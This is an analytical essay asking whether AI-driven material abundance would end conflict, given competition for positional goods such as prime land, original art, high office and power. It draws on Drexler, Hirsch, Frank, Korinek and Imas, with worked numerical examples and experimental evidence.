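# Positional goods and status competition as limits to peace through AI abundance

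## The argument that AI abundance would bring peace

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to make people so rich that they would have little reason to fight over resources, or to seize power to get them. One objection is that growth in output does not create more positional goods. These are goods whose value to their holder depends on how much others have, or goods in fixed supply, access to which depends on relative income or rank. Common examples are high office, the best land, an original painting and power over other people. The strength of this objection depends on how the argument for peace works.

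The argument usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, though definitions vary. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that OpenAI means a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks whether a system could have arrived at general relativity from what Einstein had to work with. The economic scenarios usually add robots that can do any physical task. Together these would bring material abundance, meaning a very large output of reproducible goods at prices that are low but still above zero. The argument for peace needs only material abundance, not the stronger idea of post-scarcity, a supposed condition in which everything people need is freely available. The economist Anton Korinek objects to the word "post-scarcity".

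### Drexler's premises

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has given the argument its most explicit form. He set it out with a series of graphs in a 2018 talk in London, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title. The name builds on the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and no one worse off. A "Paretotopian" outcome is an accessible future that a wide range of people alive today would strongly prefer to the present.

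Drexler begins with two parties, which might be individuals, companies or states, dividing a fixed stock of resources. Their interests are directly opposed because whatever one gains, the other loses. Suppose each starts with 0.5 units. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90% of the larger stock leaves the other with 0.15 units. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party left with a tenth of it still has 200 times what it started with. Drexler puts historical growth of the world economy at around 3.5% a year. At that rate, output takes about twelve years to grow by half and about two hundred to grow a thousandfold. He claims that AI could bring thousandfold growth within the period over which decision-makers plan.

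He then assumes that extra resources matter less as one grows richer. Specifically, he uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

The remaining premise is that a party that reaches for nearly everything provokes opposition, and the conflict may destroy what both sides stood to gain. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that "greed brings risk" and concluded that the gains from trying to grab everything are negative after accounting for this risk. He also concluded that each party does best to aim for a division the others will find reasonably fair.

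### A worked example

Drexler uses diagrams and assigns no probabilities, so the following example adds numbers to his two cases. Two equal parties have logarithmic utility, measured from what they hold today. They can split the enlarged total evenly, or one can try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, both have only what they started with.

If total resources grow by a factor *G*, an even split gives each party a gain of ln *G*. A successful grab gives the winner 90% of the total, which is 1.8 times an even share, for a gain of ln(1.8*G*). With 1.5-fold growth, the gains are 0.41 and 0.99, so a grab is worth attempting unless its chance of failure exceeds about 59%. With 1,000-fold growth, the gains are 6.91 and 7.50, and the highest acceptable chance of failure falls to about 8%. Millionfold growth lowers it only to about 4%.

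This looks like a clear result for Drexler. It arises because abundance raises what the greedy party stands to lose, from 0.41 to 6.91. The gain from greed stays the same, since under plain logarithmic utility, moving from 50% to 90% of the total is worth 0.59 at every scale.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed grab forfeits the expansion. Suppose instead that the struggle destroys nothing, and that a party whose grab fails ends up with the tenth of the enlarged total that it had meant to leave to its rival. The grab then pays whenever it fails less than about 27% of the time. This threshold is the same for any amount of growth, so abundance has no effect on the incentive. Drexler's assumption fits a nuclear war well, but it is much less suited to a quick seizure of power inside one country that leaves the factories and data centres running.

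The other way to defend the argument is to assume that wants satiate faster than logarithmic utility implies. The table varies only the shape of utility and keeps the original assumption about failure. Each entry is the highest risk of failure at which a grab is still worth attempting.

| How well-being responds to resources | 1.5-fold growth | 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each unit is worth as much as the last | 71% | 44% |
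| Logarithmic: each doubling is worth the same | 59% | 8% |
| Satiating: well-being approaches a ceiling (1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the multiple of present holdings) | 47% | 0.04% |

Once resources have expanded greatly, a party whose wants can be satisfied would reject almost any risk, while a party with linear utility would still accept a gamble with a 40% chance of failure.

Drexler is aware that logarithmic utility does not fully support his argument. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who lives on $100,000 a year and compares two choices: $100,000 or $200,000, and $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility values the two differences equally, but Drexler says most people would be far more motivated to double their present income than to double a windfall that would already have changed their lives. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on one's situation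 when judging it, and that no fixed utility function works well across such a range of wealth. This seems right as psychology, and it moves his argument from the middle row of the table towards the bottom one. However, his conclusion then rests on a judgement about how people see very large gains from a much lower income, which he supports with an appeal to common sense and no data.

The same footnote adds the condition that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, repeats this condition, specifying one large move rather than a series of small steps. His illustration shows why he needs it, since a thousandfold expansion amounts to about seventeen successive expansions of 50%, and a party that looks only one step ahead faces the 59% threshold each time instead of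 the 8% one. The parties also have to foresee the expansion and believe in it. Drexler conceded in 2018 that serious policy discussion had no room for such assumptions, and much of his talk was about preparing plans that governments could adopt once events had changed their minds.

### Security, status and power

Drexler also gives reasons for optimism that do not depend on the utility curve. Some desires can be fully satisfied. Information goods, which he expects to become more important, are non-rivalrous, so one person's use of a design or a piece of software takes nothing away from anyone else's.

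Wealth matters for security as well as for comfort, since a rich neighbour can buy weapons. To address this, Drexler appeals to defensive stability, in which each side can protect itself even though others hold far more resources. States today face a security dilemma: weapons that one side regards as defensive look aggressive to the other, and an arms race follows. Drexler thinks that advanced production could let states deploy purely defensive systems, and that new methods of verification could assure each side that the other was not preparing to strike. In the 2024 essay, he asserts that defensive stability is achievable but leaves the case for it to other work. In the later synthesis, he acknowledges that much depends on it, because abundance addresses motivation but not security. He adds that no one can be confident of winning an AI race, because too much about rivals' capabilities will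 stay hidden. If he is correct, this strongly supports his argument, since a threshold of 8% allows little uncertainty about the outcome.

His claims about status are more modest. In the talk he imagined abolishing poverty while preserving everyone's relative wealth, so that the billionaires build starships and the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. In the essay he writes more soberly that the value people place on relative status "can limit goal alignment", but that large differences in wealth become compatible with a high standard of living for all. This should reassure people who want to keep their rank, but it does less for people who want a higher one, because they still can't rise unless someone else falls.

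Drexler then makes his most important concession, that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". He links this problem to the insecurity of the weaker among unequal parties, and in the talk he said that reducing oppression while leaving status positions intact is harder than ending poverty. In another footnote, he writes that competition for resources may be the root of war, but that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear have since become causes in their own right, and their effects would persist even if that competition disappeared entirely.

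### Others who expect abundance to favour cooperation

Hassabis has made a similar case to a much larger audience. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described a world of "radical abundance" in which fusion, better batteries or superconductors make energy almost free. Cheap energy would make desalinated water plentiful and rocket fuel easy to produce, and asteroid mining would follow over some decades. He argued that limited resources ultimately make human affairs zero-sum, and that this is a major source of conflict, though not the only one. But he expects a shakeout of ten or fifteen years first, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

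The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse come closer to Drexler's reasoning in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that decision-makers who knew how large the gains would be might care much more about managing the transition well and much less about getting a slightly larger share. They also argue from risk aversion that most people pay an increasing premium to avoid catastrophic losses as they grow richer, and that rising incomes have gone together with a lower likelihood of war.

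MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the timing of an agreement to share matters. Before anyone knows who will lead, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so might bind themselves to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it no longer has that incentive. The preference for the guarantee again depends on diminishing returns, since a party with linear utility would be indifferent between the two options.

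Such parties may not be rare, since people whose ordinary wants are satisfied may be left with the aims that have no limit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats it as reasonably likely that people will have linear preferences, meaning that they value each additional unit of resources as much as the last, but argues that they could still strike a bargain. In its example, each party values simulations of itself a thousand times more than a good that everyone values. If all of them agree to spend their resources on the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as it could fund alone, which it values a thousand times more than the simulations it gave up. This bargain requires a good that everyone wants and a way to enforce the agreement.

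Enforcement is a weak point in all of these arguments. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on whether AI could end great-power rivalry, draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. This is true for poor states as well as rich ones, but they still fight because they hide information and cannot credibly promise to keep to a settlement later. Greater wealth increases what peace would preserve, but it does not make promises more believable, and the essay grants that rapid change makes commitment harder. It proposes using AI that can hold weapons and enforce agreements. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, also imagines AI agents that negotiate cheaply on behalf of millions of people in his personal essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, but he admits that whoever holds political power cannot credibly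 commit not to exploit it tomorrow.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such writing, groups these ideas into one cluster, in which abundance makes cooperation attractive, easy bargaining makes it practical, and strong defences keep it stable. The survey's main criticism is that nobody has explained what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives. It also says the reasoning works only if the parties have diminishing marginal utility and care more about absolute gains than about relative position. It treats status as a worse problem than linear utility, because status is zero-sum however rich everyone becomes. Hassabis conceded much the same point when Perrigo objected that land is finite and that there would still be wealth to amass. He replied that the world would stop being zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective", but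 that people would probably still want power, and politics would have to deal with that.

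## Positional goods in Hirsch and Frank

Economists had a theory of goods that growth cannot multiply long before anyone discussed AGI. Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. In the material economy, producers can keep raising supply by using more raw materials or using them more efficiently. Vatiero's *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods* quotes the definition of the positional economy, which covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or prone to crowding as more people use them. *Social Limits to Growth* (Lucas and Jackson, 2017), a commentary named after Hirsch's book, illustrates the contrast with an apple, which people eat because it tastes good, and a fast car, which loses much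 of its value once the motorway fills with other fast cars.

### Where the scarcity comes from

Hirsch traced positional scarcity to three sources, one of which is physical. The philosopher Yvette Drissen points out in *A Losing Game* that no one can make more Rembrandts, because Rembrandt is dead and only the paintings he made himself count.

Hirsch's direct social scarcity arises when people enjoy a good because others lack it. *Positional goods and legal orderings* (Pagano and Vatiero, 2018) describes how families in the medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano built about eighty towers, useless as homes or fortifications, to show off their power and wealth. Cheaper stone could have let every family build a tall tower, but they could not all have had the tallest.

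Incidental social scarcity can arise without any taste for exclusiveness. People move to a suburb for space and quiet with shops nearby, and each new arrival takes some of that away. *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty First Century* (Holt 2016) observes that building further out does not solve the problem, because the new residents spend longer commuting. Hirsch treated competition for top jobs in a similar way. Someone may want to run a company for the pay or the interesting work and not care whether anyone envies them, but the job's authority would disappear if everyone shared it.

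Technology can relieve some congestion, for instance by making journeys faster. It can do less about the scarcity of a dead artist's work, and nothing about the scarcity of goods that people value only because others lack them.

### Growth and the crowd on tiptoe

Hirsch's central claim is that growth raises demand for positional goods without raising their supply. As people grow richer, they spend less of each additional dollar on food and refrigerators and more on location, status and careers. Holt supports this by pointing to limits on how much one person can eat or use, not by measuring household budgets.

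Drexler's case for peace rests on a similar premise. If people's material wants are satisfied, they have less reason to fight over material goods. On Hirsch's account, however, they then compete for things that one person can have only if another does not.

Hirsch's best-known image is a crowd watching a parade: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." The same thing happens with education. Suppose a hundred people compete for ten good posts and employers favour graduates. When only ten people have degrees, every graduate gets a post. When fifty have them, five times as many people have paid for a degree, but there are still ten posts, so four in five graduates miss out. They take lesser jobs and push people with fewer qualifications further down, and employers may start asking for a master's degree. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2026) quotes Hirsch's remark that the value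 of his education depended partly on how much "the man ahead of me in the job line" had.

Nobody can stop a credential race alone. Anyone who forgoes a degree falls behind those who have one, and each person who gets a degree makes the others' degrees worth slightly less. Hirsch wrote that "choice in the small does not provide choice in the large". In a market, people can choose whether to get a degree, but not whether to live in a society with a credential race.

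Education is a less pure example of a positional good than Hirsch suggested. His son Donald Hirsch wrote 25 years later, in *Note Biografiche*, that a better-educated workforce makes the whole economy more productive, so schooling is not zero-sum, although employers also use degrees to filter applicants. Another son, Philip, questioned whether positional competition simply follows affluence, since families in East and Southeast Asia had competed over education for longer than those in Europe or North America. If he is right, a thousandfold rise in wealth need not cause status competition to rise as much, because culture and advertising also affect how much people care about status.

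### Expensive goods and Veblen goods

A good can be expensive without being positional. A medical scanner is expensive because it takes skilled labour and costly parts to build. When manufacturers learn to build scanners cheaply, more hospitals buy them, and the scanners that hospitals already own work as well as before.

Veblen goods differ from Hirsch's positional goods because their high price is part of their appeal. In a model by Bagwell and Bernheim, luxury brands are no better than budget brands, but people pay more for them to signal wealth. A large enough price cut can reduce demand for a luxury brand because buying it no longer signals wealth. A beachfront house is positional in Hirsch's sense because the coast is limited and richer people can outbid poorer ones, but its buyer may gain nothing from the high price.

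Later writers changed the definition. The economist Robert Frank calls a good positional if its usefulness depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, gives the example of a job interview suit, which makes a worse impression when other candidates wear better ones. Philosophers mostly follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who in 2006 defined positional goods as those whose value to the holder depends on how much the holder has compared with others. Tyssedal (2026) argues for returning to Hirsch's concept, which he takes to mean goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, instead thinks Hirsch meant goods that confer status because only a minority can own them.

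The choice of definition affects what one expects from material abundance. Under Hirsch's definition, abundance leaves positional goods as scarce as before. Under Frank's, factories can make positional goods in any quantity, but cheap production may just lead everyone to compete with bigger houses and better suits.

### Frank's spending race

Frank's main contribution was to explain why people who care about rank spend their money badly. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) begins with two choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others have six and two weeks where others have one. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house but the longer holiday. Housing is therefore more positional than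 leisure, and people work too many hours to pay for houses that will outdo other people's.

A positional externality is the loss that one person's gain in standing imposes on others. Frank compares the resulting competition to an arms race, in which two countries buy weapons to keep up with each other and end up poorer and no safer.

Pagano and Vatiero set out the logic as a game between two workers, adapted from one of Frank's examples. Each chooses between a safe job and a risky job that pays more. The numbers here are illustrative. The safe job pays 10. The risky one pays 12 but carries a danger that the worker counts as a cost of 3, which leaves 9. If rank does not matter, both take the safe job. Now suppose that the better-paid worker gains 2 from being ahead and the other loses 2 from being behind. Each worker's payoff is then:

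| | Other worker takes the safe job | Other worker takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe job | 10 | 8 |
| Takes the risky job | 11 | 9 |

The risky job is now better for each worker whatever the other does. Both take it and get 9, when both could have had 10, and neither ends up ahead of the other.

The race depends on people caring more about rank in pay than about rank in safety. Suppose the worker with the safer job also gained 2 and the other lost 2. The two comparisons would cancel out, and both would choose safety again. Frank likewise argues that countries would have no reason for an arms race if falling behind in consumption hurt them as much as falling behind in weapons.

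Adding 1,000 to every entry in the table changes nobody's choice, so a general rise in living standards does not end the race by itself. But if the workers become so rich that the extra pay of 2 is useful only for comparison, the risky job is worth only 7 before counting rank, and a gain of 2 in standing no longer makes up for the danger. Abundance would then end this race, unless people came to value standing more as their other wants were met, which Hirsch expected them to do.

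Frank developed these ideas in two books. *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) is about how people sort themselves into groups. Within a firm, pay usually varies less than productivity does. Frank argues that this is because the most productive workers accept less than they are worth in return for high rank, while the least productive receive more than they are worth for putting up with low rank. A person who cares little about status can accept low rank for the extra money. This trade is possible because people value rank differently, which is also why Drissen objects to calling positional competition "zero-sum". One colleague may want a promotion far more than another minds missing it, so the gains and losses in well-being need not add up to zero even though the ranks are fixed.

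*Luxury Fever* (1999) is about spending. *Vanity Fair*, The New Republic's review of the book, describes a treadmill with no obvious stopping point, on which people buy things that bring little or only temporary pleasure. In the 2005 paper, Frank describes how such spending spreads. When the richest people build larger houses, those just below them come to expect more, and so on down the income scale.

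### Taxing the race

Frank's remedy is a progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income and savings, and the government would tax the difference, less a standard allowance, at rates that rise with spending. A household that earns $200,000, saves $50,000 and has an allowance of $30,000 would pay tax on $120,000. If the tax leads everyone at the top to build a smaller extension, their houses still rank the same by size, and the money they save can go to something less positional. Frank compares the tax to a charge on pollution. In the example of the two workers, a 75% tax on the extra pay of 2 would take 1.5 from a worker who chose the risky job. Both would then choose the safe one, and neither would pay the tax.

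The tax may not be as painless as this suggests. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on conspicuous consumption, finds that the spending pattern that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than they were in the race for status, because they in effect pay for the harm they did to those below them. It compares them to a factory polluting a river. Xiao finds that softer competition helps students on average when few have exceptional ability, but can hurt them on average when enough do, because exceptional students gain a great deal from standing out.

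Pagano and Vatiero discuss legal remedies, such as minimum safety standards that workers cannot bargain away and unions that negotiate for all of them. They warn that law also creates positions, since one person's claim is another person's duty. They also treat power as a positional good, which liberal countries restrict through antitrust, labour and public law. Each of these remedies needs an authority over all the competitors, and no such authority exists over rival states.

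### Evidence that people care about rank

In the best-known survey, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway questioned about 250 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared most about rank in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about rank in holidays.

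People at one American university are not representative of people in general, but studies elsewhere have found similar patterns. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the exercise in France with mostly consistent results. The Overcoming Bias post *Mea Culpa* began as a complaint that *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence about which goods are positional, but ended up citing four studies with such data. In one of them, a random sample of Swedes cared a great deal about relative income and cars but much less about relative leisure and car safety. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* gives Frank less support. Its respondents also cared about relative position in holidays and insurance, and about the absolute quality of their cars and houses. Frank's race depends on people caring more about relative position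 in some domains than in others, so a smaller difference means less waste.

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) is stronger evidence because it uses people's reported happiness rather than their answers to hypothetical questions. Luttmer matched an American survey, which interviewed the same people in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, to average earnings where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours reported being less happy. Following the same people over time helped him rule out the possibility that unhappy people had moved to rich areas. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this implies that if everyone in a neighbourhood got the same raise, none of them would be much happier. But the result comes from ordinary American incomes, so it can't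 safely be extended to a thousandfold increase that ended poverty and disease.

Frank also cites evidence from behaviour, including a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite. In that study, women were 16 to 25 percent more likely to seek paid work if their husbands earned less than their sisters' husbands did. Frank also notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. That is more than twice the growth that he says traditional theories predict from the median earner's income. The increase fits his account of spending that spreads downwards, but cheaper credit or lower building costs could also have made houses larger.

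### Objections

Surveys of this kind may overstate how much people care about rank for its own sake. Respondents give up nothing by choosing an imaginary salary, and they may suspect that a low rank would mean a worse neighbourhood whatever the question says about prices. Luttmer's study addresses the first problem. Frank largely accepts the second and uses it to support his argument. He says spending races arise less from envy than from the fact that many rewards depend on relative spending. Families that fall behind on housing, for example, must send their children to below-average schools. Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that such harms are tangible enough to meet John Stuart Mill's test, under which the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

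This is a good defence of the tax, but it weakens the case for permanent limits to abundance. If parents compete over houses to reach good schools, excellent teaching for every child would remove much of the reason to compete. The desire for rank itself would remain, and the studies do not cleanly separate it from the desire for good schooling.

The journalist Timothy Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, also objects that Hirsch treated things as fixed that people can expand. He grants that only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, but the number of companies is not fixed, and neither is the number of good jobs in each. James McClure and Dwight Lee (2024) make a related argument against Frank's tax in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, drawing on Joseph Schumpeter's view that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities over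 time. Rich people's spending on early versions of a product may pay for the development of cheap versions that everyone uses later, and a tax that discouraged this spending could slow that process.

These critics are right about much of what Hirsch called positional, including most skilled work. Their argument is weaker for goods that consist only of rank. Schumpeter's process can give everyone a car, but it can only move the satisfaction of owning the best car in the street from one person to another.

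A more promising reply is that people can choose among many status ladders. Lee argues that people can almost always opt out of a positional contest and live happily, for example in Omaha instead of Manhattan, or without a Rembrandt. On a single ladder, more competition or more prizes cannot raise the average rank. Xiao measures a person's status as the share of people below them plus half the share at the same level, so the average across everyone on the ladder is one half however a seller divides them into tiers. But if ten people care about ten different pursuits, each of them could come first, instead of only one. Frank's account of workers sorting themselves among firms is similar, as is his view that people compare themselves mainly with those nearby.

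How far this helps depends on the contest. *Polycentric status contests* (2025) warns that rich societies may be less peaceful than many assume if status competition overruns them, but argues that some positional contests are worse than others. People can found new sports, orchestras and online games without limit, and few suffer from losing in them. They have less choice about entering contests that decide where their children go to school. They have the least choice about contests for political power, because people who stay out must still live under the winner. Pagano and Vatiero quote Plutarch's story that Julius Caesar, passing a small village, said he would rather be first there than second in Rome. Caesar still pursued power in Rome, and about twelve years later he marched on the city with an army.

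## What stays scarce after AGI

Hirsch and Frank wrote about economies that grew by a few percent a year. Economists who study AGI have asked which goods would stay scarce if growth were far faster. The answer depends partly on what "scarce" means. Korinek explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, because a positive price means that using the good for one purpose requires giving up another. A good can therefore be both plentiful and scarce. Output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, but people must still choose, in his example, between spending a hundred million dollars on training an AI system and on relieving hunger in Africa. He expects such choices to continue after AGI, so he prefers the term "material abundance".

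### Relative prices

Relative prices, meaning the price of one good measured in units of another, can't all fall together. If a robot that once cost as much as a house comes to cost a hundredth as much, a house costs a hundred robots. Korinek makes this point in reply to a common prediction in Silicon Valley that AGI will make the price of everything fall. He argues that relative prices are what matter, and thinks computers, robots and human labour may become cheap relative to housing, energy and food.

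He works out which prices will rise by asking what producers can make more of. An advanced Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 when he was writing, partly because few factories could make it. He still counts it as reproducible because he expects the same computing power to cost much less within a few years. Land is an irreproducible factor, an input that nobody can produce more of. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main limit on output and was worth far more relative to other things than it is now. Human labour then became the limit, and wages rose along with output. AGI and capable robots would make labour reproducible too, leaving land, energy and raw materials as the limits on output.

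Korinek adds two kinds of scarcity that don't come from limits on production. People can copy the Mona Lisa almost perfectly, but they still care about the original, partly because its scarcity makes it a status symbol. Patents and copyright create the second kind by law. Any number of people can use a drug formula at once, but the patent holder can charge for it, and some patients can't afford a treatment that costs almost nothing to produce. He suggests that societies may want to reconsider this trade-off once AGI speeds up invention.

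His simplest model of an AGI economy has no land, only technology, ordinary capital, human workers and machines that can replace them, so nothing in fixed supply limits its growth. The list of irreproducible factors explains why a real economy might grow more slowly, and he uses it to think about prices and policy. He worries about political stability because people may lose their wages and the value of their skills, but he does not predict that they will fight over status.

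### A hundred beach houses

An example shows how relative prices work when the supply of one good grows and the supply of another does not. Suppose a coast has room for 100 beach houses, and the rest of the economy produces 900,000 crates of manufactured goods a year. People spend a tenth of their income on renting beach houses and the rest on crates. Total annual income is then worth 1 million crates, of which 100,000 goes to rent, so each house rents for 1,000 crates a year.

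Robots now raise the output of crates 1,000-fold, to 900 million. There are still 100 houses by the sea, and people still spend a tenth of their income on them, so the rent on each also rises 1,000-fold, to a million crates. If all incomes have risen in step, a house takes the same share of a family's income as before, and the same 100 families live in the houses. A family that earned 900 crates a year and could not afford a house now earns 900,000 and still can't afford one.

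How much the rent rises depends on the share of income people are assumed to spend on beach houses. If that share grows to half, as Hirsch's account of growing demand for positional goods might suggest, the rent rises 9,000-fold. If people lose interest and spend only 1%, it rises about 91-fold. The number of houses is the same in both cases, and as long as everyone's tastes shift alike, relative wealth still decides who gets one.

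Incomes may not all rise at the same rate. In Korinek's baseline scenario for AGI, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. If total income rises 1,000-fold, a family that earned 5,000 crates and rented a beach house could see its income rise only 100-fold, to 500,000 crates. It would be 100 times richer in manufactured goods but no longer able to afford the rent. Whether the family would call this outcome Paretotopian depends on how much it valued the house.

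A society could also choose not to allocate the 100 houses by wealth. If families took turns of a week each, the houses would serve 5,200 families a year. Access would be fairer, but nobody could live there all year.

### Which kinds of scarcity can ease

Korinek notes that people can find ways around physical limits. High land prices led builders to put up skyscrapers, and may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. Fusion could greatly increase the supply of energy, and better technology should make it easier to convert energy and raw materials into each other. Matter, or equivalently energy, may in the end be the only irreproducible factor in the universe. But these workarounds help much more with some goods than with others.

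| What is scarce | Can people increase the supply? | What stays limited |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and robots | Yes, by building more factories | Little, though the price stays above zero |
| Patented medicines | Yes, if the law allows cheap copies | Possibly the incentive to invent |
| Energy and raw materials | Yes, by a very large amount | The total matter and energy within reach |
| Prime land | Partly, by building upwards or settling elsewhere | The particular place |
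| Original works of art | No, because a copy does not count | The original |
| High office | No, because sharing authority dilutes it | Authority over others |

Energy is scarce but expandable, so two countries that both want more of it can both have more. The supply of prime land is more strictly fixed. A tower on the beach lets more people see the water but also crowds the beach, which is the kind of scarcity Hirsch found in the suburbs. A colony on Mars would add land, but not in central London. High office is positional by nature, since doubling the seats in a parliament would halve each member's share of the vote. Limits on energy and materials are therefore poor evidence that rivalry will survive abundance, and limits on places and offices are much better evidence.

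### Paying for a human

Human time may also stay scarce, and people may want more of each other's time as machines make other things cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move towards relational goods, which people value partly because a human provides them. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade clothes. He points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

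The first part of Imas's argument is about how people's spending changes as they get richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their income on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than three-quarters of shifts like this, and changing prices for about a quarter. Second, he thinks people want things more when others want them and can't have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison.

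The evidence for the second part comes from experiments. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, offered 118 people the chance to buy a custom T-shirt. Each participant wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anyone who had written a higher figure bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by misstating the shirt's value to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median figure was $5 among those still allowed to buy, compared with $2.50 when nobody was barred.

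In a second experiment of this kind, 100 people each named a price for an art print in two situations, one where everybody could buy it and one where a random 40% could not. The median price rose from $4 to $6 when some people were excluded, a substantial effect but smaller than the near-doubling from exclusion that Imas reports in his essay.

The effect also depended on how much the excluded people wanted the print. In a study of 446 people, Imas and Madarász told some participants that the others in their group wanted it at least as much as they did, and told the rest that the others wanted it no more than they did. When the number of people who might be barred rose from one to three, the first group's bids rose by an average of 68 cents, while the second group's did not rise significantly. These participants cared about other people's unmet desire for the same object, whereas people in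 Frank's spending race care how their own consumption ranks. Random exclusion could satisfy this motive without changing what anyone else consumed. Not everyone had it: in the first group, about half bid more as exclusion increased, and a fifth bid less.

Sellers can profit from the motive by deliberately creating scarcity. In the study of 100 people, a seller would have earned more by turning away 40% of customers at random if each print cost at least $2 to make. Below that cost, the seller would lose too much profit on each customer turned away. The study's model implies that turning away some smaller share would still raise profit, but cheap production weakens this reason for making things scarce.

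Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI changes the value of exclusivity. They asked people to bid on art prints, varying how much AI was involved and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-made art. Imas explains the gap by saying that people assume AI could reproduce anything it makes. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, for AI-made prints, it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500. Both accounts suggest that exclusivity adds more value when a human made the object, but the 21% figure conflicts with his claim that it adds none when AI did.

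Imas sees the desire for exclusivity as good news because it sustains jobs. He says education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He does not claim that workers will keep their present share of total income, and he accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb much of that income. His argument has a gap, because someone who wants to stand out can rent a beach house instead of hiring a personal chef, and most of the money goes to a landowner. The experiments also involved T-shirts and prints worth a few dollars. They show that many people value exclusivity, but not that people value it more as they grow richer.

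Korinek agrees that some customers will want a human therapist or childminder because the connection feels authentic. But he expects this demand to weaken as machines improve and choosing a human means giving up more quality.

A relational good need not be positional. A patient who wants a human therapist does not need other patients to go without one. If everyone spent five hours a week caring for someone else, everyone could receive five hours of care. Rivalry begins when people want the same famous therapist, or want a service because others can't get it. Some of the scarcity Imas describes could therefore persist without dividing people into winners and losers.

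### Status when everything else is free

In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) consider an extreme case in which everyone has a machine that produces any good at no cost. A pair of Prada trainers that sells for €870 today would confer no status, because anyone could have an identical pair. People who still wanted status would look for things that require human time, which would stay scarce because each person has only 24 hours a day. Paid work, markets and probably money would therefore survive. They concede that the argument fails if the machine can also copy human beings. They also regard competition through consumption as better than many other ways of establishing rank, including open conflict.

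Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this part of the future economy the "status games economy". They expect people to use cryptographic records to prove that a human made something, and human involvement to become a Veblen good. Live theatre would be expensive because performers can't produce more of it cheaply. Unlike Korinek, they assume that shortages of energy and matter are really shortages of knowledge, which enough computing power would overcome. Even if this is nearly true of energy, originals and prime land would stay scarce.

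### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, doubts that people will spend most of their money on one another's services. In the same conversation with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past who might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and that they would spend everything else on singers. But people invented many other things to buy, and they still spend a negligible share of their income on singers. Trammell thinks AI will most likely have a similar effect by creating new machine-made goods, though he says it could go either way.

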